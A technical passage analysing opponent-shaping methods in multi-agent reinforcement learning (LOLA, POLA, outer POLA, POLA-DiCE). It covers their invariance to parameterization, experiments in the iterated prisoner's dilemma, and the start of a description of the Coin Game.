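When the penalties are heavy and the steps short, ideal POLA turns into a corrected version of the LOLA formula. For a small change δ in parameters, the KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, an expansion that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in its treatment of single-agent methods. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy reacts to each parameter. Let g be the gradient of the loss. Minimising gᵀδ + (β/2) δᵀFδ gives

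δ = −(1/β) F⁻¹g.

The direction F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. For a table of logits, F is diagonal, and its entry for state s is w_s p_s(1 − p_s), where p_s is the probability of cooperating in that state and w_s is the state's weight in the average.

An invertible matrix Q between the stored numbers and the logits now cancels. The gradient on the stored numbers is Qᵀg, and their Fisher matrix is QᵀFQ. The change in the logits is therefore

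−(1/β) Q(QᵀFQ)⁻¹Qᵀg = −(1/β) F⁻¹g,

with no Q left in it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly describes the natural gradient as invariant to invertible linear transformations of the parameters. A network has far more weights than the five states, so its Fisher matrix has no inverse. A generalised inverse gives the same change in logits if the weights can move each state's logit independently. Sakos and colleagues needed this rank condition for their correction too.

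If the map from parameters to policy is nonlinear, the natural gradient is invariant to parameterization only for very small steps. In the single-choice example, we can directly compare an agent that stores its logit with one that stores its probability.

| Penalty weight | Natural gradient, logit stored | Natural gradient, probability stored | Exact proximal step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5622 | 0.5625 | 0.5616 |
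| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.809 |

At a weight of 4, the three results agree closely. At 0.5, the natural gradient gives two different policies, while the proximal step gives one.

Applying the approximation to both of POLA's problems, with fixed state weights, gives

Δx₁ = −(1/β_out) F₁⁻¹ [∇₁L₁ − (1/β_in) (∇₁∇₂L₂)ᵀ F₂⁻¹ ∇₂L₁],

where the gradients and Fisher matrices are for the players' logits. This is the LOLA update with F₁⁻¹/β_out in place of αM₁ and F₂⁻¹/β_in in place of ηM₂. F₁ and F₂ depend only on the policies and the state weights, so the players' parameterizations have dropped out.

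The formula also gives a rough conversion between β_in and η. At the coin-tossing start, with equal weights on the five states, each diagonal entry of F₂ is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, so 20/β_in plays the role of η. For LOLA with plain tables at f = 4/3, the update pointed towards reciprocity once η exceeded a value slightly above 1, which for ideal POLA corresponds to β_in below about 19. Storing twice each logit in the opponent's table multiplied LOLA's threshold by 4, but it doesn't change the threshold for ideal POLA.

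### What the penalty still leaves to choose

The remaining choices are the divergence and the state weights, and the result depends on both. For example, suppose one agent at the coin-tossing start takes a short proximal step against a fixed opponent, without shaping. With a penalty weight of 10 and equal weights on all states, its logits fall by 1.0 in DD, DC, CD and CC and by 0.17 in the start state. If each state's weight is proportional to its discounted number of visits, all five logits fall by 0.83. Both updates are invariant to parameterization, but the agent's probability of cooperating on the first move falls faster with visit-based weights.

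Zhao and colleagues weight all states equally in their algorithm for exact losses and average over visited states in the one for sampled play. With the average, an unvisited state affects neither the loss nor the penalty, so the solution is not unique there. They assume throughout that play reaches every state with nonzero probability.

POLA puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, and this order matters for long steps. If the new policy comes first, the single-choice agent moves its logit by exactly 1/β, which takes its probability to 0.881 instead of 0.809 when β is 0.5. The reversed order gives a form of mirror descent, which combines a linear approximation of the loss with a divergence penalty. Kuba and colleagues (2022) built a general framework for policy updates with such penalties, called mirror learning, and Zhao and colleagues list its connection to POLA as future work.

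### Relatives of POLA

Single-agent reinforcement learning had already moved from measuring updates in parameter space to measuring them in policy space. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, which improves a policy while limiting its KL divergence from the previous one. The paper also derives two older methods from its update. Using a linear objective and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence gives the natural policy gradient. Keeping the linear objective but limiting the squared distance between parameters instead gives the ordinary policy gradient. LOLA relates to POLA as the ordinary policy gradient relates to TRPO.

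PPO, a later and simpler method, has one version that adds a KL penalty with an adaptive weight and another that clips the objective. POLA is closest to the first, but its weights are fixed. Zhao and colleagues mention adaptive weights as a possible extension. They describe POLA-DiCE, their algorithm for sampled play, as LOLA-DiCE with a TRPO- or PPO-style update in place of the policy gradient.

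TRPO and PPO treat other players as part of the environment, and a KL limit alone does not produce reciprocity. Zhao and colleagues make this point about MATRL, in which each agent computes its own TRPO update and the agents then solve a game between their old and new policies. MATRL does not shape what the opponents learn. Zhao and colleagues compare it to LookAhead, which anticipates the opponent's step without trying to influence it and leads to unconditional defection.

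No version of LOLA that explicitly uses the natural gradient or mirror descent seems to have appeared by 2026, but some methods move part of the calculation out of parameter space. *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a variant of LOLA in which the agent predicts and shapes the change in the opponent's action instead of in the opponent's parameters. This removes M₂ from the shaping term, but the agent still follows a gradient on its own parameters, so M₁ remains.

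Lee and colleagues take a different route. In their method, a trained network reads the agent's own experience after each match and outputs a change in log-odds for every state. A separate calculation then adjusts the weights of the policy network to produce that change. It uses three steps of the form

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + Λ)⁻¹u,

where u is the change still needed and Λ is a small damping term that keeps the matrix invertible. The logits move by JJᵀ(JJᵀ + Λ)⁻¹u, which is close to u when the damping is small. The factor JJᵀ that distorts an ordinary gradient step therefore almost cancels. The method does not simulate an opponent's step, so it has no M₂ to remove.

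### Whether real opponents learn this way

Invariance is clearly useful in agent 1's own update, since agent 1 can choose how it learns. The simulated opponent, however, is supposed to predict what another learner will do, and a real opponent that trains by gradient descent on its weights learns in a way that depends on its parameterization. If agent 1 knows the opponent's parameters and learning rate, LOLA's simulated step is exactly the step a naive opponent would take against agent 1's current policy. Ideal POLA ignores the parameterization, so its prediction may be worse.

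The pre-conditioned table is an extreme case. At the coin-tossing start, a naive opponent with this table raises its logit in CD and lowers the others, whereas a short proximal step with the KL penalty lowers all of them. POLA therefore gets the sign in CD wrong, and changing β_in doesn't correct it because that changes the length of the step but not its direction.

Even with a tabular policy, the opponent in ideal POLA updates differently from a naive learner. A naive learner that adjusts its logits changes the logit in state s by η times the gradient. For small steps and equal state weights, POLA's opponent changes it by an amount proportional to the gradient divided by p(1 − p). If β_in is chosen so that the two agree at p = 0.5, POLA's opponent moves 2.8 times as far as the naive learner at p = 0.9 and about 25 times as far at p = 0.99. POLA therefore overestimates how quickly a naive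 learner moves away from a near-deterministic policy.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes opponent shaping in general as differentiating through an update map, a function that takes the opponent's current internal state and the shaper's behaviour and returns the opponent's next state. In LOLA, the state is the opponent's parameters and the map is a gradient step. In the paper's own method, the state is the opponent's beliefs. POLA's map is a proximal step between policies. In each case, the accuracy of the shaping term is limited by how accurately the map describes the opponent.

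Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this objection directly. Their main argument for an invariant opponent concerns cases in which agent 1 cannot see the opponent's parameters and must infer its policy from its actions. LOLA then has to assume a parameterization, and its update depends on which one it assumes. Agent 1 no longer has the advantage of knowing the opponent's true gradient step, and guessing a parameterization may work worse than using a rule that does not depend on one.

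One further reply is that LOLA's prediction already fails when both players shape each other, as they do in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The opponent's real update is then neither LOLA's gradient step nor POLA's naive proximal step, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that POLA is not consistent in this sense. Another reply is that many reinforcement learners limit how far their policy moves. A naive opponent that trains with TRPO or with PPO's KL penalty would probably behave more like POLA's model than LOLA's.

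These replies weaken the objection but don't answer it in its strongest case, when the opponent is known and follows the gradient of its weights. Zhao and colleagues judged the methods by how often pairs of agents reach reciprocity, and did not compare either simulated step with the opponent's actual next policy. LOLA failed with the pre-conditioned tables even though its model was accurate, and an inaccurate model can still lead to good outcomes if it gives a stable incentive to reciprocate.

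Ideal POLA also needs almost as much information about the opponent as LOLA. Lee and colleagues note that both methods require the opponent's payoffs and learning rule, as well as its parameters or a fitted model of its policy. The weight β_in replaces the opponent's learning rate. Agent 1 cannot observe this weight and has to choose a value for it, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

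## Outer POLA and the tests with one-step memory

Outer POLA approximates ideal POLA and needs less computation. Agent 1 still solves a proximal problem for its own policy, but its simulated opponent takes a single gradient step, as in LOLA. Zhao and colleagues use this version in the prisoner's dilemma with one-step memory.

### One update, pass by pass

Agent 1 needs its own parameters θ₁, the opponent's parameters θ₂, the opponent's step size η, a step size α₁ for its own search, and the penalty weight β_out. It then does the following:

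1. Copy θ₁ into a working set of parameters u.
2. Simulate the opponent's naive step against u, which gives v = θ₂ − η∇₂L₂(u, θ₂), and keep v as a function of u.
3. Compute L₁(u, v) + β_out K(u), where K(u) is the KL divergence from the old policy π(θ₁) to the working policy π(u), averaged over the five states with equal weights.
4. Move u against the gradient of this sum with step size α₁, differentiating through v.
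5. Return to step 2 until u stops changing, then adopt u as the new parameters.

Step 2 always starts from θ₂, so the simulated opponent is never more than one step from its current policy, however many passes agent 1 makes. Agent 2 runs the same procedure with the roles swapped.

The first pass is exactly a LOLA update with step size α₁, because at u = θ₁ the KL divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero and β_out has no effect. The penalty starts to act in the second pass, when the working policy has moved away from the old one. LOLA stops after one pass, while outer POLA continues until the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel.

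The single-choice example from the previous section shows what the extra passes achieve. There is no opponent, and the agent minimises −q + 4 KL(0.5 ‖ q), where q is its probability of cooperating. Suppose α₁ = 0.2, and one agent stores its logit while another stores a third of its logit.

| Pass | q, logit stored | q, a third of the logit stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
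| 3 | 0.530 | 0.595 |
| Limit | 0.562 | 0.562 |

After one pass the two agents behave differently, as they would after an ordinary gradient step. They still converge to the same policy, one gradually and the other by oscillating around it. With α₁ = 0.3, the second agent would never converge. This fits Zhao and colleagues' remark that the outer learning rate affects only the speed and stability of convergence.

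The stopping point has a simple form. Let G be agent 1's loss after the opponent's simulated step, x_s agent 1's logit in state s, and p_s and q_s its probabilities of cooperating in s before and after the update. The gradient of KL(p_s ‖ q_s) with respect to x_s is q_s − p_s, and each state has a weight of 1/5. If the parameters can move each logit independently, the passes therefore stop when, in every state,

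q_s − p_s = −(5/β_out) ∂G/∂x_s.

Neither α₁ nor agent 1's matrix M₁ appears in this condition. As with ideal POLA, however, several policies may satisfy it.

Under this condition, the slope of G in each logit is at most β_out/5 at the stopping point, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. For tabular policies, Silent-Zebra used β_out = 0.1 at every f, so the limit was 0.02. At the coin-tossing start, the slope of the agent's own return alone was 0.5 in four of the five states. With such a small penalty, agent 1 moves almost all the way to a policy that no small change would improve, given how it expects the opponent to respond.

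### The opponent's parameterization still matters

The simulated opponent takes its step in parameter space, so G still contains the opponent's matrix M₂. Outer POLA makes agent 1's own update invariant to parameterization, as long as the passes converge and the solution is unique, but the simulated response remains as sensitive to parameterization as in LOLA.

Silent-Zebra's settings at f = 1.33 reflect this. In the table below, "own step size" means α for LOLA and α₁ for outer POLA.

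| Method and policy | η | Own step size | β_out | Policy updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA, table | 3 | 25 | none | 30 |
| LOLA, network | 0.4 | 0.05 | none | 100 |
| Outer POLA, table | 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Outer POLA, network | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Outer POLA, pre-conditioned table | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

The best η for outer POLA is 20 times as large with a table as with a network, whereas a fully invariant method would need no such adjustment. Outer POLA makes only two or ten updates, but each contains many passes, so the number of updates understates the computation involved. Still, both methods needed little computation in this game, and most of the experiments took minutes on ordinary processors.

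Tuning η can restore the length of the opponent's step but not its direction. At the coin-tossing start with f = 4/3, using a plain table and η = 5, the step lowers the opponent's logits in DD, DC, CD and CC by 2.5 each. With a pre-conditioned table and η = 0.4, it lowers the logits in DD, DC and CC by 2.3 each but raises the logit in CD by 1.1.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the remaining sensitivity with the two behaviourally equivalent networks that gave very different policies after one LOLA update. After one outer POLA update, the two policies were much more similar, though not identical. Some difference is expected because the update still contains M₂.

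According to Silent-Zebra's commands, this demonstration used networks with only two hidden units and a β_out of 5, while the training runs with networks used β_out values between 0.05 and 0.13. A heavier penalty makes a unique solution more likely, as the example with two equally good solutions showed. The close match at β_out = 5 is therefore good evidence of near-invariance for moderate steps, but weaker evidence for the much longer steps taken in training.

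### The training runs

The main experiment tests every combination of five cooperation factors (1.1, 1.25, 1.33, 1.4 and 1.6) and three kinds of policy: a plain table of logits, a neural network, and the pre-conditioned table. Both players use the same learning rule and the same kind of policy, and start close to random play. Each combination has 20 runs with exact losses. Zhao and colleagues tuned the step sizes separately for each combination, raising or lowering a value until the results stopped improving, and report the setting with the highest share of successful runs.

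A run counts as successful, or as having "found TFT", if it meets two conditions:

- The players cooperate with each other with high probability and earn more than 80% of the socially optimal reward.
- Each player cooperates with a probability below 0.65 when the other player has just defected.

In this game the average reward per player is f − 1 times the share of cooperative moves, so the 80% condition means cooperating on more than 80% of moves, whatever f is. The second condition excludes players who cooperate unconditionally and players who cooperate after mutual defection, such as those using win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats the last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Zhao and colleagues call the thresholds somewhat arbitrary and also publish the average probabilities.

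By this criterion, LOLA always succeeded with plain tables, failed with networks at the lower values of f, and never succeeded with pre-conditioned tables. Outer POLA succeeded with both tables and networks and kept most of its performance with pre-conditioned tables, a result that Lee and colleagues later reproduced. As a check, Zhao and colleagues tested values of f below 1, where mutual cooperation gives a lower reward than mutual defection, and every method defected.

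The table gives the probability of cooperating in each state, averaged over both players and all 20 runs. It leaves out LOLA with plain tabular policies, whose averages matched TFT at every f.

| f | Method and policy | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | LOLA, network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | LOLA, pre-conditioned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
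| 1.1 | Outer POLA, table | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | Outer POLA, network | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | Outer POLA, pre-conditioned | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 1.33 | LOLA, network | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 1.33 | LOLA, pre-conditioned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.33 | Outer POLA, table | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.33 | Outer POLA, network | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
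| 1.33 | Outer POLA, pre-conditioned | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1.6 | LOLA, network | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 1.6 | LOLA, pre-conditioned | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.6 | Outer POLA, table | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1.6 | Outer POLA, network | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 1.6 | Outer POLA, pre-conditioned | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

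With networks, outer POLA's advantage over LOLA depends strongly on f and is largest at low f, where the temptation to defect is strongest. At f = 1.33, LOLA agents cooperate after mutual cooperation with an average probability of 0.41, against 0.99 for outer POLA. The 0.41 probably averages some runs that reached reciprocity and more that fell into defection. At f = 1.25 and below, Silent-Zebra found no setting in which LOLA succeeded even once. At f = 1.6, the reward for cooperating is high enough that LOLA's networks learn to reciprocate almost as reliably as outer POLA's.

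At every f up to 1.4, pre-conditioned LOLA cooperates in CD and almost nowhere else, as described earlier. At f = 1.6, the average cooperation probability is 0.87 in CD and 0.10 in each of the other four states. About a tenth of the agents probably learned the reverse policy, which cooperates everywhere except in CD. In the earlier example with the same matrix, a gradient towards TFT pointed in the direction of the reverse policy. This policy cooperates after mutual defection, so it fails the second condition.

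Outer POLA also has a weak result, with the pre-conditioned table at f = 1.1. The average agent cooperates with a probability of 0.87 after mutual cooperation (CC), but only 0.29 after it has defected and the other player has cooperated (DC). If two players with exactly these averages met, a single defection would usually lead to lasting mutual defection, and they would cooperate on only about 12% of moves at γ = 0.96. The averages may not match any single run, so 12% is not an estimate of how much the trained agents cooperated. But the calculation shows that players with a high probability of cooperating in CC can still cooperate little overall if they rarely return to CC.

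### How much of the gain comes from invariance

LOLA and outer POLA simulate the opponent in the same way and differ only in agent 1's own update. On pre-conditioned tables at f = 1.25 and above, LOLA failed completely, while outer POLA reached high average reciprocity. This supports Zhao and colleagues' belief that an agent's own update is more sensitive to parameterization than the opponent's simulated step.

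Outer POLA differs from LOLA in that it penalises changes in behaviour and makes many passes, recomputing the opponent's response each time. A useful control would run the same passes with a penalty on the distance between parameters. That update would still depend on the parameterization, so any success it had would come from the longer optimisation. Zhao and colleagues report no such run. With β_out near 0.1, the penalty hardly restrains the agent, so the control could plausibly perform nearly as well as outer POLA.

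The experiment is also a limited test of invariance, because Zhao and colleagues chose new settings for each f and each kind of policy. The results compare the best performance of each method. They don't show whether a setting that works for one parameterization works for another, and the range of η suggests that it would not. The reported success rates are also somewhat higher than fresh runs would give, because they come from the same runs used to choose the best settings. This affects both LOLA and POLA, so it should not favour either much.

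With 20 runs per combination and no error bars, small differences in success rates are weak evidence. A method that fails all 20 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The differences at the lower values of f are far larger than that.

### Whether a single defection pays

A reciprocal policy gives a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate only if the opponent loses more than it gains by defecting. The calculation below tests this condition, which the 0.65 threshold does not, and is an addition to Zhao and colleagues' analysis.

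Suppose that both players are cooperating, and the opponent defects once and then goes back to cooperating.

1. In the round of the defection, the opponent gains 1 − f/2, as it would against TFT.
2. In the next round the agent is in state CD and cooperates with probability φ, its forgiveness. If the agent defects instead, the opponent earns f/2 less. The expected loss, discounted by one round, is γ(1 − φ)f/2.
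3. In the round after that, the agent is in CC or DC. A reciprocal agent cooperates in both, so the opponent loses nothing more.

The defection pays if 1 − f/2 is larger than γ(1 − φ)f/2, which means

φ > 1 − (2 − f)/(γf).

For TFT, φ is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier condition that TFT sustains cooperation when f is above 2/(1 + γ). The formula also agrees with "generous tit-for-tat", a standard version of TFT that forgives with probability 1/3. Lee and colleagues include it among their training opponents. In their game, a lone defector earns 5, two cooperators earn 3 each and a lone cooperator earns 0. For these payoffs, the same reasoning limits the forgiveness probability to 1 − 2/(3γ), which approaches 1/3 as γ approaches 1.

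Some forgiveness is useful because if one of two strict TFT players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and don't return to steady cooperation. The limit on forgiveness is the point beyond which an isolated defection becomes profitable.

Zhao and colleagues give γ = 0.96 for their experiments with sampled play, but no value for the game with one-step memory. Silent-Zebra's commands don't set γ, so these runs used the program's default. Foerster and colleagues used 0.96 in the original version of the game, and Lee and colleagues used it in their variant of outer POLA, so 0.96 is the natural assumption. The table compares the limit at γ = 0.96 with the average forgiveness of the outer POLA agents.

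| f | Limit at γ = 0.96 | Table | Network | Pre-conditioned table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.49 | see below |
| 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 1.33 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1.6 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

At f = 1.33 the networks' average of 0.45 is just below the limit, so a single defection loses slightly more than it gains. At f = 1.1 their average of 0.49 is more than three times the limit, and a single defection clearly gains more than it loses. The plain tables exceed the limit by almost as much at f = 1.1, so the network does not cause the excessive forgiveness there. The pre-conditioned agents at f = 1.1 need a separate calculation because they rarely cooperate in DC, contrary to the third step.

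The conclusion at f = 1.33 would reverse if γ were below about 0.92. At f = 1.1 the conclusion is the same for any γ, because the limit there cannot exceed 0.18 even with no discounting.

The formula assumes that the agent always resumes cooperation in DC. If it does so with probability r, each punishment lasts longer on average, and the limit becomes

φ > 1 − (2 − f)(1 − γ(1 − r))/(γf).

For the networks, r is 0.94 at f = 1.1, 0.87 at f = 1.25 and 0.85 at f = 1.33, which raises the limits to about 0.20, 0.45 and 0.54. The last limit also accounts for an average of 0.99 rather than 1 in CC. The networks at f = 1.33 are then further below the limit than under the simple formula, while those at f = 1.25 are almost exactly at it. Slow recovery also explains the pre-conditioned case at f = 1.1. Against an agent that played those averages, defecting after mutual cooperation would not raise a player's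 return, because the agent would rarely return to cooperation afterwards.

The best reply to a policy with one-step memory needs only one-step memory, so comparing the opponent's choices in each state is enough to find it. Against the average network at f = 1.1, the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. This earns the opponent about 0.17 per round in the long run, compared with 0.10 for steady cooperation. The outer POLA agent would lose about 0.05 per round, worse than the 0 it would get from mutual defection.

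Against the average network at f = 1.33, an opponent that always defects would earn a total discounted return of about 1.7, compared with 8.1 for one that always cooperates. The networks' average probability of cooperating in DD is close to 0, so they stop cooperating with an opponent that keeps defecting. At low f, however, they are vulnerable to occasional defections. For the game with one-step memory, Zhao and colleagues report only how the agents behave with the partners they trained with, not how they respond to an opponent that defects occasionally.

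The analysis above treats the reported averages as one agent's policy, but they combine 40 agents. At f = 1.33, an average of 0.45 could come from half the networks forgiving with probability 0.26 and half with probability 0.64. Both halves would meet the criterion for having found TFT, but an opponent would gain by defecting against the more forgiving half. For f below about 1.5, the criterion's threshold of 0.65 is higher than the limit in the simple formula, so a run can count as having found TFT even though its agents do not deter a one-time defection.

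At f = 1.1, a mixture cannot fully rescue the result, because more than a third of the networks would have to be above the limit of 0.20 to produce an average of 0.49, even if those networks always forgave. Finding the exact share would require the probabilities from each run.

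## Training neural policies from sampled play with POLA-DiCE

Outer POLA relies on the exact formula for each player's loss, which requires a short list of states. A player who remembers the whole game may act differently after every possible history. Each round has four outcomes, so a 50-round game has about 4 × 10²⁹ histories after which the players must move, far too many for a transition matrix. The same problem arises on small grids. Two players and one coloured coin on nine squares have at most 1,458 arrangements, but the list of states is much longer if the players' policies also depend on earlier moves.

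Zhao and colleagues designed POLA-DiCE for these games, where players have to estimate their losses from sampled play. It keeps both of ideal POLA's nested problems and solves each approximately with a fixed number of gradient steps.

### Derivatives from sampled games

To estimate an ordinary policy gradient, a learner multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions that led to it, and averages over many games. LOLA also needs the derivative of the opponent's gradient with respect to agent 1's parameters. Those parameters affect a sampled game only through the probabilities of agent 1's actions. The sampled rewards are fixed numbers, so differentiating the opponent's estimated gradient again misses agent 1's influence. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) solved this in *DiCE* by multiplying each reward by exp(τ − τ̄), where τ is the summed log-probability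 of both players' actions so far and τ̄ is the same number treated as a constant. This factor always equals 1, so it leaves the estimated return unchanged, but the factor's derivative is the factor itself times the gradient of τ. Repeated differentiation therefore keeps producing the right terms, and Foerster and colleagues proved that the estimates are correct on average for derivatives of any order.

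The sampled estimate of the shaping term can be very noisy even if it is correct on average, because each reward is multiplied by two random quantities, the log-probability gradients of agent 1 and of the opponent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values in the prisoner's dilemma with one-step memory. With 100,000 samples, the correlation was 0.999 for first derivatives and 0.97 for second derivatives. LOLA-DiCE learned to cooperate in this game with batches of 64 games, while the original LOLA estimator did not learn stably at that size and needed batches of about 4,000.

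Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what a player will earn from its current position, reduces the noise further. This leaves only the part of the reward that was better or worse than expected. The original DiCE estimator had no baseline for higher derivatives. *Loaded DiCE* (2019), by Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, adds one, and Zhao and colleagues use that version in all their sampled experiments. A second network, the critic, learns the baseline. It also estimates the rewards a player would earn after the sampled game ends, which matters because about 13% of the total discounted weight lies beyond round 50 at γ = 0.96.

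### One update, with two loops

Agent 1 starts with both players' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and a simulator of the game. (Zhao and colleagues also tested agents that must infer the opponent's policy from its actions.) The numbers K and M set how many inner and outer steps it takes. One update goes like this:

1. Copy θ₁ into working parameters u.
2. Copy θ₂ into v, the simulated opponent.
3. Sample a batch of games between u and v. Estimate the opponent's loss from them, add β_in times the KL divergence from π(θ₂) to π(v), and move v one gradient step with step size α₂. Do this K times, with new games each time, and keep v as a function of u.
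4. Sample another batch between u and the resulting v. Estimate agent 1's loss, add β_out times the KL divergence from π(θ₁) to π(u), and move u one gradient step, differentiating through all K inner steps.
5. Return to step 2 until u has moved M times, then adopt u as the new θ₁.

POLA-DiCE averages the KL divergences over the states that occur in the sampled games, because averaging over all 10²⁹ histories is infeasible. As in outer POLA, the simulated opponent starts again from θ₂ on every outer step.

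With M = 1 and both penalties set to zero, POLA-DiCE is the same as LOLA-DiCE, in which the opponent takes K plain gradient steps and agent 1 takes one. If K is also 1, the two algorithms are the same for any values of β_in and β_out because, as in outer POLA, a penalty has no effect on the first step of a loop.

### Why two inner steps are not enough for invariance

Zhao and colleagues used two inner steps (K = 2) in their main runs, so the inner penalty affects only one step. A simple calculation, not in their paper, shows how much dependence on the parameterization remains.

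Suppose the opponent makes a single choice and starts at a probability of 0.5. Replace its loss by a straight line and the KL divergence by its quadratic approximation. Let m be the factor by which the parameterization multiplies a push on the logit, so m = 1 if the opponent stores the logit itself. After K steps, the logit has covered this fraction of the distance to the proximal solution:

1 − (1 − α₂β_in m/4)^K.

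The table uses α₂ = 0.005 and β_in = 10, the values from the full-history prisoner's dilemma.

| m | 2 inner steps | 20 inner steps | 200 inner steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 22.2% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

After two steps, the opponent with m = 10 has moved more than nine times as far as the one with m = 1, close to the tenfold difference a plain gradient step would give. After 200 steps, the two distances are within 10% of each other. Zhao and colleagues took 100 to 200 inner steps in one small experiment with exact losses, and reported that invariance was incomplete even there.

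Agent 1 has to differentiate through every inner step, so the program must keep every inner batch in memory until the outer step is finished. Each additional inner step therefore leaves room for fewer games per batch, and smaller batches give noisier gradients. In the Coin Game with opponent modelling, going beyond four inner steps did not make cooperation more reliable, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this trade-off is the reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a post about a method that avoids these derivatives, describes differentiating through several learning steps as neither stable nor tractable. This fits the difficulties with recurrent networks but is too strong in general, since LOLA-DiCE handled several steps well with tabular policies.

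Memory does not limit M in the outer loop, because no outer step has to be differentiated through the ones before it. Agent 1 takes 200 outer steps per update, and Zhao and colleagues found that raising M helped more than raising K. POLA-DiCE is therefore likely to be much closer to invariance in agent 1's own update than in the simulated response.

### The prisoner's dilemma with full history

Both experiments use the same kind of network. At each step, it passes the current state through a layer of 64 hidden units and feeds the result into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps a running summary of its inputs so far. An output layer turns this summary into action probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, the input is the same six numbers as in the one-step game, but the GRU lets the policy depend on all previous rounds.

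Each batch contains 2,000 games of 50 steps, with γ = 0.96. Agent 1 updates its own weights with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradient, at a learning rate of 0.003. The other settings differ between methods and games. The numbers of updates come from Silent-Zebra's commands.

| Setting | LOLA-DiCE, dilemma | POLA-DiCE, dilemma | LOLA-DiCE, Coin Game | POLA-DiCE, Coin Game |
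| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner steps K | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outer steps M | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Inner step size α₂ | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| β_in | none | 10 | none | 5 |
| β_out | none | 100 | none | 150 |
| Policy updates | about 20,000 | about 100 | about 50,000 | about 250 |

The dilemma uses f = 1.33, so two steady cooperators each earn 0.33 per round. Zhao and colleagues trained each method with 10 random seeds and plotted the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

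Pairs of POLA-DiCE agents came close to an average score of 0.33. Pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents cooperated in some runs but often learned to always defect, so their average score was low.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the trained agents against an opponent that always defects. The best possible score against this opponent is 0, and an agent that kept cooperating would earn −0.335 per round. POLA-DiCE agents scored close to 0, so they stop cooperating with an opponent that never cooperates.

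Neither score means much alone, because unconditional cooperators would get a perfect score with each other and unconditional defectors would get a perfect score against the defector. Together the scores rule out both kinds of policy, even though they are averages over seeds. If one run in ten had ended in unconditional cooperation, the average score against the defector would have been about 0.03 lower, and any run ending in mutual defection would have lowered the average score between learners.

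LOLA-DiCE failed despite extensive tuning. Zhao and colleagues tried eight inner step sizes from 0.005 to 0.2, several outer and critic learning rates, and two inner steps, and none made reciprocity more consistent. They tuned POLA-DiCE much less in this game. POLA-DiCE gave similar results with β_out at 30, 100 and 200, but it was more sensitive to α₂ and β_in. They expect that more inner steps would reduce this sensitivity. This is consistent with the calculation above, where a simulated opponent that stops after two steps ends up at a point that depends directly on the step size.

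The size of an update varies considerably over the range of β_out. Suppose an agent at the coin-tossing start follows only its own return and shifts its logit by the same amount after every history. If its 200 steps converged, each update would lower its probability of cooperating by about 0.07 at β_out = 30, 0.02 at 100 and 0.01 at 200. These updates are much smaller than those in the tabular runs of outer POLA, where β_out was 0.1.

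The size of the simulated opponent's step is unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods. Ignoring the penalty, POLA's two inner steps of 0.005 move the opponent about a fifth as far as LOLA's single step of 0.05, but in the Coin Game POLA's opponent moves up to about 13 times as far. LOLA's tuning range included steps comparable to POLA's in both games. LOLA-DiCE lacked the outer loop, in which agent 1 improves its policy 200 times while the opponent's starting policy stays fixed. As with outer POLA, the experiments do not separate the effect of that repetition from the effect of measuring distance between policies.

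### The Coin Game

The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, replaces the choice between cooperating and defecting with movement. A red and a blue agent move around a 3 × 3 grid that always contains one coin, either red or blue. When an agent collects the coin, a new one appears in the other colour. An agent earns 1 for collecting a coin of either colour, but if the coin matches the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

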